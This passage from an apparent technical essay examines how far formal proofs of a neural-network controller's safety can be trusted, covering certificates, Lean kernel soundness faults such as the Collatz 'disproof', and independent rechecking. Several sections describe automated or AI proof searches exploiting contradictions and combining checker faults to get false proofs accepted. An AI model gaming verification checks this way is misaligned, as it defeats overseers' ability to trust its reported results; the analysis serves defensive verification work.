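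The same trick would defeat the 0.1 margin in the cart's proof. Near four million, single-precision numbers are 0.25 apart, so a network that adds four million and then subtracts it can introduce an error of up to 0.125. Rounding is a small risk in an honestly trained network, and a modest margin covers it, but no fixed margin is enough for a network from an untrusted source unless somebody also bounds the rounding.

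Murray's own certifier adds such a bound to the test. It rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted and, on most models, few of the others. He proved the theory in Rocq, taking some standard facts about matrices as axioms, but the program he ran is a separate Python one with no proof of correctness.

Rounding can also produce a contradiction when neither program has a bug, because the certifier can prove a true statement about a different function from the one the theory defines. If a theory defines the altered classifier by its rounded arithmetic and imports one of the 24 refuted certificates as a claim about that definition, evaluating the classifier on the two images contradicts the imported claim.

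### Certificates

A certificate lets a proof assistant use a verifier's work without trusting the verifier. The two-neuron network is small enough to show a whole one. Let d be the deviation N(x) + 0.5x, and let a = ReLU(−x) and b = ReLU(x). The definition of d gives the equation

d − 0.4a + 0.6b − 0.5x = 0.

To prove that d stays above −0.2 on the track, the verifier assumes that d ≤ −0.2 for some x between −1 and 1 and looks for a contradiction. It splits the problem by the sign of x.

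- If x ≥ 0, then a = 0 and b − x = 0. Adding −0.6 times the equation b − x = 0 to the main one gives d − 0.4a + 0.1x = 0. But d is at most −0.2, a is 0 and 0.1x is at most 0.1, so the left side is at most −0.1 and cannot be 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then b = 0 and a + x = 0. Adding 0.4 times the equation a + x = 0 gives d + 0.6b − 0.1x = 0. The left side is again at most −0.1.

The certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves. Each leaf contains the multipliers for its equations, 1 and −0.6 in one leaf and 1 and 0.4 in the other. A 1902 theorem by Gyula Farkas guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

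Marabou's certificates have the same structure but also contain intermediate bounds on neurons, each with its own justification. A checker starts at the top of the tree and confirms at each split that the branches cover every case. At a leaf, it scales the equations, adds them up and tests whether the known bounds on the variables keep the total away from zero. It never has to search, and search accounts for most of a verifier's complexity.

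The verifier can find the multipliers with rounded arithmetic, because small errors in them are usually harmless. With −0.59 in place of −0.6, the equation for x ≥ 0 becomes d − 0.4a + 0.01b + 0.09x = 0. Its left side is at most −0.2 + 0.01 + 0.09 = −0.1, so the equation still cannot hold. If an error is large enough to invalidate the argument, the checker rejects the certificate, so the error can waste the user's time but cannot make the checker accept a false result.

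But the checker's arithmetic must also be reliable. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. Remi Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a proof assistant with exact arithmetic, and proved that if the new checker accepts a query's certificate, the query has no solution.

Exact arithmetic is slow because fractions need more digits as a program adds and multiplies them. Murray found that computing the number L with exact fractions was prohibitively slow for large networks. He instead used ordinary double precision, tracked the largest possible rounding error, and proved that the result is never too low. This ran orders of magnitude faster. A certificate checker could use the same method, but its correctness would be harder to prove.

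The other obstacle is the certificate's size, because every case the verifier had to consider adds a leaf to the tree. For the car's network of over 20,000 nodes, storing one multiplier per network node at each of a million leaves would take over 20 billion numbers. Certificates are therefore much more practical for small control networks than for large ones.

Even a correct certificate proves only that its query has no solution. Whether the query describes the intended network depends on file formats and conversions. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, one of the most common operations, in a single sentence with no formula. VNN-LIB, the language in which competitors receive queries, had no formal grammar until version 2.0 in 2026.

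In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by defining the network in Lean as a graph of basic operations, which Lean can interpret over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers or intervals. An outside verifier may still do the search, but Lean checks its output as a certificate against that graph, so the theorem and the certificate are about the same network. George and colleagues give the example of a network with the wrong padding at the edges of an image, whose certificate is valid but applies to a computation that nobody wanted.

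This approach defines the network explicitly, so a false axiom about the network could cause the contradiction in the N(0.3) example. Checking a certificate removes the need for the axiom. TorchLean does not verify the GPU code that runs large networks at full speed. George and colleagues treat that code as an outside program, so a guarantee about the deployed controller still has to assume that the code computes what the graph describes.

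### Answers from compiled code

Checking a large certificate in Lean takes a lot of arithmetic, and the kernel's evaluator is slow. With a shortcut called `native_decide`, the user supplies a test that returns "true" if the desired statement holds. Lean compiles the test to machine code, runs it, and, if the result is "true", adds an axiom that lets the proof use that result. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the compiler and the library functions behind the test become part of the trusted base.

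The nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 used this shortcut. Trail of Bits had found that Lean's function for extracting a substring behaved differently in Lean's logic than in compiled code.

1. A user asks for a piece one byte long at an astronomically large position in the string "a truly marvelous proof".
2. By the definition in Lean's logic, nothing is there, so the piece is the empty string. Lean's ordinary evaluator proves this.
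3. The compiled function returns the entire original string. `native_decide` adds an axiom on the strength of that answer.
4. The empty string therefore equals a string that is not empty, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows, like everything else.

This is the same problem as the cart's false bound, but with strings instead of a network. An outside program's answer has become an axiom, and it differs from the result that the theory can calculate for itself.

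Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch five days later. Lean's command for printing axioms lists the extra axiom behind the proof, but the blue check marks in the editor do not show it.

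A program that checks network bounds uses many library functions for arrays and numbers, though verifying a controller does not require cutting strings at extremely large positions. Each of these functions has a logical definition and a compiled version, which must agree on every input. As with kernel faults, an engineer is unlikely to hit a disagreement by chance, but an automatic search might find one.

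Compiled evaluation is often unnecessary for a small controller. The kernel can easily evaluate the cart's two-neuron network on the twenty pieces of its track, or check the two-leaf certificate, and neither calculation adds an axiom. Compiled evaluation becomes tempting for networks with thousands of neurons, where an engineer has to choose between trusting a compiler, trusting a verifier, and putting more work into a certificate small enough for the kernel to check.

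## Whether a hidden contradiction would matter in practice

A guarantee depends on many things, and an engineer with limited time may wonder how much of it to spend on the consistency of the theory. Alan Turing and the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued about a similar question in 1939, when Turing attended Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics at Cambridge. Turing had published his theory of computing machines three years earlier. Their exchange appears in *Wittgenstein's Lectures on the Foundations of Mathematics, Cambridge, 1939*.

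### Turing's bridge

The argument began with the liar paradox. If a man says "I am lying", it follows that he is not lying, and from that it follows that he is. Wittgenstein thought this harmless because nobody does anything with such a sentence. He suggested that anyone who feared that everything would follow from the contradiction could adopt a rule against drawing conclusions from it. Turing replied that the harm would come when the mathematics was applied, because a bridge might fall down. Over the next two lectures Turing argued roughly as follows.

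1. Clerks use a system of calculation to design a bridge.
2. If the system contains a contradiction, a clerk who follows its rules can get a false result. In Frege's logic, for example, Russell's paradox could lead to a wrong multiplication.
3. The clerk may not notice, because the contradiction is hidden.
4. A bridge that relies on the false result may fall.
5. So nobody can be confident in applying the system until they know that it has no hidden contradiction.

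Wittgenstein's reply also has five steps.

1. A bridge falls either because the engineers used a wrong natural law, such as a wrong coefficient, or because somebody miscalculated.
2. Whether a natural law is right is a question of physics, and engineers can get it wrong in a consistent system too.
3. A clerk who uses Russell's paradox to get a wrong product is not doing what anyone would call multiplying.
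4. Arithmetic does not rest on Frege's logic, so a contradiction there does not spoil the multiplications people have already done.
5. A contradiction is therefore no more likely to cause trouble than anything else, and people can deal with it when they find it.

Most commentators have been critical of Wittgenstein. *Wittgenstein on Contradiction and Consistency* (2013) records that the philosopher Charles Chihara called Wittgenstein's remarks "absurd". Chihara also thought that the first step of the reply overlooked the possibility that the clerks follow every rule correctly but the rules themselves are unsound. Engineers who rechecked their data and retested their physics would then find no errors.

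Matthíasson (2020), in *Contradictions and falling bridges*, defends Wittgenstein on two grounds. First, if the clerks have a rule against drawing conclusions from a contradiction, then anyone who draws one has miscalculated, and a careful check will find the mistake. Second, if the system yields a false law of motion as well as the true one, the false law is what endangers the bridge. Matthíasson also points out that paraconsistent logics, which block the inference from a contradiction to every other statement, already exist. Mathematicians have used them to study set theory and analysis.

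The first defence fails for the proof assistants in use. In Lean, Rocq, Agda and Isabelle/HOL, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof that relies on this breaks no rule, and rechecking it reveals no mistake. The missing possibility that Chihara pointed out is therefore a real one for the cart.

Adding Wittgenstein's rule to a proof assistant would block many sound proofs, because they often draw conclusions from contradictions. In the two-neuron network, for example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) cannot both be positive. A proof that goes through every combination of signs derives a contradiction from the case where both are positive, and then counts the bound as proved in that case. The rule would also be insufficient, as Turing objected, because one could reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. Curry's short proof does this, since it never contains a statement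 together with its negation.

The second defence is correct but incomplete. The outward-pushing cart leaves its track because it moves from 0.8 to 1.2, which has nothing to do with paradoxes about sets. But a wrong coefficient gives particular wrong answers, which measurements can expose. If gusts reach 0.35 instead of 0.2, someone can detect the error with an anemometer. In an inconsistent theory, someone can prove any false claim, even when every measured quantity in the model is right.

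Wittgenstein's reply also assumes that somebody would recognise a wrong multiplication. A colleague who saw a clerk write 12 × 12 = 150 would object even if the rules allowed it. A kernel checks only whether each step follows the rules, so this safeguard exists only if a person reads the proof.

According to *Not a difference of opinion* (2024), Wittgenstein was not disputing Turing's prediction that disasters would occur. If that is right, their exchange does not settle how often a contradiction would lead to disaster, and the answer depends on who is calculating and for what purpose.

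### Three separate claims

Talk of a bridge that falls "because of a contradiction" runs together three claims. For the cart, they are:

- The theory contains a contradiction.
- This particular proof uses it.
- The controller is unsafe.

The theory can contain a contradiction that the proof never uses, even if the proof uses the axiom that causes it. For example, the axiom that (a/b) · b = a for all numbers leads to 0 = 1 when b = 0. The cart's proof might use this axiom to simplify (x/2) · 2 to x, which is correct. If the axiom were restricted to non-zero b, the same proof would work once it stated that 2 is not 0.

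A proof can also use the contradiction when the controller is safe. Suppose someone derives 0 = 1 from the careless axiom and uses it to prove that a cart with N(x) = −0.5x never leaves its track. The proof is worthless, but the cart does stay on the track, because its next position is never more than 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 from the middle. Paulson (2023), in *Wittgenstein on natural science, mathematics and logic*, likewise writes that he knows of many cases where a proof was incorrect but the theorem still held.

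If someone discovers a contradiction in a proof assistant's theory, the owners of controllers verified in that theory first need to find out whether their proofs depend on it. The discovery alone is no reason to recall every controller. If a proof does depend on the contradiction, the owners lose that proof but keep any other evidence they have, such as simulations and test runs. Years without an accident do not show that the theory is consistent, because a safe controller stays safe even if its proof is invalid.

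### Where verified systems have failed

Experience so far supports Wittgenstein's relaxed attitude. In the discussion that Schmalz started, Paulson said he had never seen a soundness bug spoil anyone's work. He blamed spoiled work on other causes, including proofs of irrelevant properties, bad models and bad axioms. He added that soundness is vital, but that users still have to know what they are doing.

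Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) provide more systematic evidence in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that its protocol, the procedure by which the servers coordinate, behaves as specified. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

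Eleven of these concerned the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Another Verdi crash occurred in code generated from the verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function on another server ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

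Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The program did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood the intended property differently. In Chapar, a test program checked a condition it had just established, so the check could never fail.

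The remaining three bugs were in the verification tools. The most serious was in the program that managed IronFleet's builds. It stopped reading the verifier's summary before the line that reported that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it passed any program, even one that asserted "false". An unsound kernel would have had the same effect, but this fault was in a few lines of message-parsing code.

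Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the verified protocols for more than eight months and found none. Of the 555 bugs reported over a year in four comparable unverified systems, 12 were protocol bugs. The search did not cover the core of the verifiers, so it cannot show that the verifiers were sound. But if a fault in a verifier had let through a false theorem about a protocol, the protocol would have had a bug, and the search might well have found it.

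Similarly, the fuzzing campaign against the compression library lean-zip found no memory faults in the verified code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes two faults outside that code. One was the array fault in Lean's runtime. The runtime adds 24 bytes to the size a program requests. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes for an enormous array.

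The other fault was in the code that opens archive files, and nobody had stated a theorem about that code. A 156-byte file whose stated size is several exabytes makes the code request that much memory and crash. Both faults are compatible with Lean-zip's main theorem, which is that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original.

| Kind of error | Example for the cart | Cases in verified software |
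|---|---|---|
| Specification | the starting range has its ends swapped | requests carried out twice (IronFleet); a check that cannot fail (Chapar); no theorem about archives (lean-zip) |
| Model of the surroundings | a gust of 0.35 | lost and duplicated messages (Chapar); a crash while saving data (Verdi) |
| Runtime and resources | the control computer runs out of memory | stack overflow (Verdi); array sizes (Lean's runtime) |
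| Tools around the checker | a script reports success after a crash | the build program (IronFleet) |
| Theory or kernel | an accepted proof that the outward-pushing cart is safe | none found in these systems |

Fonseca and colleagues explain why the verified parts did so well. A verified component can fail only if its programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the verification hides it. Someone who tries to prove a wrong protocol correct will normally get stuck, even in an inconsistent theory, because they are very unlikely to hit the contradiction by accident. In the surrounding layers, however, a single error, such as a wrong assumption about the disk, is enough to lose data.

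Paulson's priorities are therefore right for an engineer who designs a controller and then proves it safe. That engineer will prevent more accidents by spending an hour measuring the floor or rereading the specification than by spending it on the consistency of inaccessible cardinals.

### When the search does not care about truth

All this experience comes from people who wanted their theorems to be true. They had reasons to believe in their design before they tried to prove anything, and when a proof failed, they looked for a mistake in the design. Paulson notes that mathematicians surprisingly often know whether a deep theorem is likely to be true before they prove it. People who worked this way rarely gave a checker a finished proof of a false statement.

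Mark Adams made a related objection when Paulson described his experience in 2012. He expected that companies would one day outsource proofs to contractors, and that commercial pressure would tempt some of them to exploit soundness faults. He thought people in the 1970s and 1980s must have dismissed the risk of attacks on computer security in the same way. Even without commercial pressure, an automatic search that keeps whatever the checker accepts will use a contradiction whenever that is the easiest way to get a proof. AI models have already found kernel faults that lead to contradictions.

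Using a contradiction to prove safety becomes more attractive as genuine proofs get harder. Every large network needs its own huge certificate, whereas a single contradiction, once found, works for all of them. If a controller is unsafe and the specification is right, no genuine proof of its safety exists.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that gives some idea of how quickly a blind search can find a gap. It made random changes to functions in IronFleet, such as deleting statements or preventing updates, and checked whether the result still passed verification. For three functions they chose, the tool needed on average 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version that passed but no longer filtered out duplicate requests. The gap was in the specification, not the logic, but a search that keeps whatever the checker accepts can find a gap in a kernel in the same way.

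Paulson could reply that if 18 random attempts can be enough to get past a specification, a search may never need to look for a contradiction in the theory. That is probably true for a large system with a complicated specification, where the specification deserves attention first even when the proofs come from an untrusted source. But an automatic gate for the cart has a one-line specification, |N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.2 on the track, which is the same for every proposal. The designers can study that line until they are sure of it, and a search would then have to find a gap in the verifier, the kernel or the theory.

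### When each case holds

The risk from a hidden contradiction depends heavily on how the proofs are produced, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 controllers are up for approval, 100 of them are unsafe, and the theory contains an unnoticed contradiction. If engineers write the proofs, they succeed for the 900 safe controllers and fail for the unsafe ones, except that one attempt in 10,000 uses the contradiction by accident. On average, about one approved controller in 90,000 is then unsafe. If the proofs instead come from an automated search that has found the contradiction, all 1,000 controllers pass and one in ten approved controllers is unsafe, the same proportion as before verification.

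A hidden contradiction does little harm as long as the people writing proofs have independent reasons to believe what they are proving, make relatively few attempts, and follow an argument that a person could explain. The same contradiction becomes dangerous when acceptance by the checker is the only test, some of the submitted claims are false, and somebody acts on the result without reading the proof. Wittgenstein's advice to deal with a contradiction when it appears works only if someone notices it before anyone relies on the result.

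Many projects will fall between these extremes, for instance when engineers design and test a controller and an AI system writes the proof. The design and testing probably make the controller safe, whether or not the proof is valid. But if the proof uses a contradiction in the foundations, the engineers have only their tests to rely on, although they believe they also have a theorem. This matters most for the rare situations that tests miss, which are the main reason for wanting a proof.

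The harm a false theorem can cause also depends on the machine's other safeguards. Suppose the cart has its run-time monitor, with −0.5x as the fallback. When the outward-pushing network would move the cart from 0.8 to 1.2, the monitor uses the fallback, which moves it to 0.4 instead. With a disturbance of at most 0.2, the cart stays on its track. Anyone can confirm this with simple arithmetic, even if a proof assistant has accepted a false theorem about the network.

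## Rechecking a proof with independent programs and logics

Someone who relies on a safety guarantee can recheck its proof with a program other than the kernel that accepted it, translate the proof into another theory, or prove the theorem again from fewer assumptions. How much assurance this adds depends on what the new check shares with the old one, because a fault in a shared part can cause errors in both.

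### Three degrees of independence

- *Another program for the same theory.* A separately written checker reads the stored proof and applies the same rules. A coding mistake in the kernel is then not enough to establish a false theorem, because the other program has to accept the proof too. This relieves premise 2 for the cart, that the kernel accepts only what its theory proves. It does nothing for premise 1, the theory's consistency. If the rules are contradictory, every correct program for them accepts the contradiction.
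- *A translation into another theory.* A program rewrites each step of a Lean proof as steps in, say, set theory, and a checker for set theory examines the result. This also relieves premise 2. It may not relieve premise 1, because a translator that can handle every Lean proof can also handle a proof of False. If Lean's theory is inconsistent, the target theory is then inconsistent too. The owner gains on premise 1 only if the target theory is too weak to accept everything that Lean proves.
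- *A new proof from weaker axioms.* This replaces premise 1 with the smaller assumption that the weaker theory is consistent. A contradiction that needs Lean's stronger principles can no longer affect the result. If a different program checks the new proof, premise 2 gets easier as well.

None of this helps with the other four premises. If the bound on the network is false, the translated theorem starts from the same false bound. A second network verifier could test that bound, but verifiers share assumptions too, and Szász and colleagues misled every one they tried. The cart specification with its range typed backwards can be proved in one line in almost any logic, so rechecking the proof would not reveal the error. No logic can establish how strong the draught in the laboratory is. Translation also adds work, because somebody has to confirm that the translated statement means the same as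 the original.

### The de Bruijn criterion and proof auditing

Independent checking requires a proof that other programs can read. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, separately written program can check. Anyone who distrusts the existing checkers can then write another. Henk Barendregt named the criterion after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who in the late 1960s designed Automath, one of the first languages for writing proofs that a machine can check.

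Lean's kernel has to contain a lot, so Lean satisfies the criterion only if "small" is interpreted loosely. Isabelle and HOL Light normally discard their proofs, so users have to record the steps before another program can recheck them.

Rechecking is one part of what Adams calls proof auditing in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*. An expert examines a finished formal proof sceptically, without relying on its authors' reputation. The auditor checks whether the files build and end in the claimed theorem, whether the statement and its definitions are right, whether added axioms contradict the rest, whether the proof assistant could have made an unsound inference, and whether it displays formulas correctly. A second checker mainly helps to detect unsound inferences.

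Adams's example is the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, completed in 2014, which shows that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The main text takes about 1.3 billion primitive steps in HOL Light and proves the conjecture assuming a classification of certain graphs and about 23,000 inequalities. The classification came from a program generated in Isabelle. Proving the inequalities took about 5,000 hours in about 600 separate HOL Light sessions, and a routine then admitted them as a single axiom after checking that the sessions did not conflict. An auditor who replayed only the main text would have confirmed only that the conjecture follows from the two assumptions, a conditional result much like the cart theorem without its bound on the network.

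### A claim about the Riemann proof

Newspapers began covering independent proof checking in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and at 17 million lines it was too long for anyone to read. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared it correct.

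Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* said that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* went further and claimed that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That claim leaves out premises 1 and 4, because even flawless checkers would accept a proof that used a contradiction in Lean's theory or a proof of a misworded theorem.

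Whether checkers tend to share bugs is a question of fact, and the faults of summer 2026 provide some evidence.

### The Collatz "disproof"

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture on 25 July 2026. It passed both Lean's kernel, with no extra axioms reported, and a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker.

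De Moura's account, which skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length, makes it possible to follow what happened.

1. The file declares a nested data type, whose definition applies another type, L, to some parameters.
2. To handle the nesting, Lean's kernel replaces the mention of L with an auxiliary type that it generates, and checks that.
3. If L never uses one of its parameters, the parameter does not appear in the auxiliary type. The kernel therefore never checked whatever stood in that position.
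4. The file put a malformed expression there, one that extracts a field of a record of type C from a value of an unrelated type W.
5. With this data type accepted, the file could derive False, and from False the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

Nanoda did check the position that Lean's kernel skipped. But the older version did not verify the name of the record type in expressions that extract a field, so it accepted the malformed expression. The two faults were unrelated, and the false proof relied on both.

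In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) built a separate demonstration that proves 0 = 1 using two expressions constructed to have the same hash, the short fingerprint that a kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. Brossard also ran leanchecker, a tool that replays a finished proof through Lean's kernel, and it accepted the proof. Such a replay can catch a file that bypassed the kernel, but not the kernel's own mistakes, because it uses the same kernel.

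Copying an algorithm compromises a checker's independence as much as sharing a programming language does. Carneiro's checker, Lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it ports that kernel's treatment of data types. Carneiro had already warned in 2024 that there are reasons not to use Lean itself for a truly independent verifier, and pointed to checkers in Scala and Rust.

Kiran Gopinathan reported the Lean fault on 28 July, and de Moura's team pushed a fix an hour later. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, which had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that the timing instead reflected the recent arrival of models strong enough to find such faults.

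De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works if users keep both programs up to date, since the false proof required two distinct bugs. Brossard took the case to show that independent rechecking was not sufficient. Both are right, because the newest nanoda on the day Kumar published would have rejected the proof, while a week-old copy would have accepted it. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) therefore advise users who may face malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well as Lean. Lean 4.33.0 (2026) later added a related check to Lean's own kernel, which now compares the record names in two such expressions before treating them as equal.

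### One mistake in two checkers

A single fault was enough to cause issue 14807, which Lean's developers fixed in August. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so it must stop programs from extracting data from a proof. Otherwise someone could wrap 0 in one proof and 1 in another, observe that the proofs are equal, unwrap them, and conclude that 0 = 1.

To enforce this rule, the kernel has to recognise propositions. It computed an expression's type, simplified it as far as possible, and checked whether the result was the type that all propositions have. When the simplification got stuck, the kernel should have reported an error, but it treated the expression as a non-proposition and skipped the safeguard. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1, nanoda also accepted the resulting proof of False, while the developers believe that lean4lean does not have the fault. An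 old copy of the faulty test elsewhere in the official kernel had to be fixed separately.

Nanoda did better on other faults. It rejected both exploits of the equality cache (14806). It does not use Lean's runtime, so the overflowing reference count (14838) could not affect it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* records that Lean4lean also rejects a false proof based on the equality cache.

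| Fault in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (14576) | older version fooled, through a different fault | had the same fault |
| Recognising propositions (14807) | fooled | believed unaffected |
| Equality cache (14806) | rejects the false proof | rejects the false proof |
| Reference count (14838) | unaffected | runs on the same runtime |

Four faults are too few to estimate a rate, but nanoda accepted a false proof in two of the four cases, so calling such a failure "unlikely" is too optimistic.

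### What a second checker is worth

If two checkers each accept 1 in 1,000 of the invalid proofs that arise by accident, and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 in a million (1,000 × 1,000) of those proofs.

If a tenth of each checker's errors have a shared cause, such as copied code, that cause alone lets 1 invalid proof in 10,000 past both checkers. Their remaining errors coincide less than once in a million, so they hardly change the total. Adding the second checker therefore reduces the rate of accepted invalid proofs about tenfold, rather than the thousandfold it would with independent errors. A third checker with the same shared errors would leave the rate at about 1 in 10,000, whereas three checkers with independent errors would bring it down to 1 in a billion.

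Long before anyone applied the idea to proofs, engineers hoped to achieve the larger gain by running several separately written programs side by side to protect critical systems. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random inputs.

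Six of the programs never failed, and the rest gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent errors would have produced far fewer shared failures, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. Programmers who work separately still tend to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a problem.

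People who write Lean checkers can also end up sharing errors because they can read the official kernel and port parts of it. But they have an advantage over the students, because they learn of each other's faults and can check their own code for them.

### A search that combines faults

Both figures above, one in a million and 1 in 10,000, are for invalid proofs that arise by accident. An automatic search does not submit proofs at random, and it can learn from each rejection.

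Suppose it takes about 1,000 attempts to get past either checker. Someone who needed one lucky proof to get past both would expect to make a million attempts. But a search that had found the gap in Lean's kernel could keep using that gap and vary only the expression inside it, which the kernel never checked. Another 1,000 attempts would then be enough to find an expression that nanoda also accepted, for a total of about 2,000.

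Not every pair of faults can be combined in this way. Each checker reads the whole proof, so a step that exploits a fault in one checker must also be accepted by the other. The Collatz faults could be combined because Lean ignored whatever was in one position, and nanoda accepted one kind of malformed expression.

A search can improve against a checker step by step only while it receives that checker's verdicts. Someone who trains a proof-writing system could therefore keep one checker out of training and use it only on finished proofs. This defence is weaker if the checker's source code is public, because a capable system can study the code without receiving a verdict.

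### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean's developers encourage people to write more kernels. Lean (2026) argued in a June presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena runs every submitted checker on a common set of tests to find such disagreements. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, TeX and x86 assembly.

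The tests consist of 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases for which either answer is acceptable. A checker may decline a test, and a crash or a time-out counts as declining. Two checkers can disagree on a corner case without either being wrong, so somebody still has to investigate each disagreement.

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs. These included the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche, although con-leche declined three of the 97. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which is a harmless kind of error.

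The other nine checkers wrongly accepted an invalid proof 29 times in all. These errors cluster in only 14 of the 97 tests, and in seven of those, more than one checker was wrong. If each checker's errors had been spread at random over the 97 tests, about three tests would have had errors from more than one checker. Six checkers accepted the same invalid proof, which concerns recursion over nested types. If errors were random, the chance of this happening on any test would be below 1 in 100,000. The six include two pairs with related names, so there may be only four separate programs among them, but even four would be many. Recursion over nested types seems to be one of the parts that many programmers get wrong, similar to what happened in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

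Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* reproduces the Collatz fault. In August, its results showed that an old Lean kernel, version 4.28.0, accepted the proof, while nanoda, lean4lean and the current official kernel rejected it. By late November, four months after the fault became public, a newer entry called metalean-fast had also accepted it.

Many of the tests come from known faults, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a program has no undiscovered ones. The entries are also less varied than their number suggests. Kefir and kefir-wasm are the same version of one program built for two environments. Con-leche, con-ron and con-agua decline the same nine tests, which suggests a common design.

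Rechecking takes too little processor time for that to be a reason to skip it. In the arena's measurements, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check the whole of Mathlib, nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest entry takes just over one. A proof as small as the cart's would take a tiny fraction of that.

### What supports the Riemann proof

The evidence for the Riemann proof is stronger than the newspaper's argument for it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities used the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and checkers by other developers. They ran these on an exported file, which contains no code that could interfere with a checker. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), they also confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's existing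 definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 modules compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Lean4lean also accepted every module, although five first hit a limit on computation length. Together, these checks come close to the audit that Adams proposed.

The most important of these checks is probably con-leche's. The joint statement slightly overstates the guarantee when it says that con-leche and con-ron have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, because con-leche's proof assumes that set theory is consistent and that the compiler works. Still, a trick like the one in the Collatz file would have to get past a theorem about the checker, not just exploit a second programmer's oversight. The theorem also makes it less worrying that Claude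 both helped to find the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche, which would be a serious weakness if separate authorship were the only safeguard.

A second proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add more assurance than a tenth program checking the first proof. *Understanding AI* mentions a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI assistance, which mathematicians are still examining. If the draft is correct, the hypothesis is true even if every Lean checker has the same fault.

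### Translation through Dedukti

Dedukti, a proof checker that Gilles Dowek and colleagues developed, offers a common language for proof assistants, which avoids the work of writing a separate translator for every pair. Its core contains little more than functions and their types, and users describe a theory by adding constants and rewrite rules. One such rule lets the checker replace "proof of (if A, then B)" with "function from proofs of A to proofs of B". With enough rules, the core can check proofs from quite different theories. Blanqui and Vaishnav's encoding of Lean works this way.

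A Lean proof that passes Dedukti has been checked by a separate program with a different design, which supports premise 2. However, the encoding's rewrite rules become part of the trusted base, because a bad rule can introduce a contradiction just as a bad axiom can. Premise 1 is no easier to justify, since a faithful encoding of an inconsistent theory is also inconsistent.

The gain on premise 1 comes from looking at which rules a particular proof uses. In *Sharing a Library between Proof Assistants* (2018), François Thiré translated an arithmetic library from Matita, a proof assistant whose theory resembles Rocq's, into a simple form of higher-order logic and from there into five other systems. This was possible because the library's proofs, which lead up to Fermat's little theorem, do not need most of Matita's theory.

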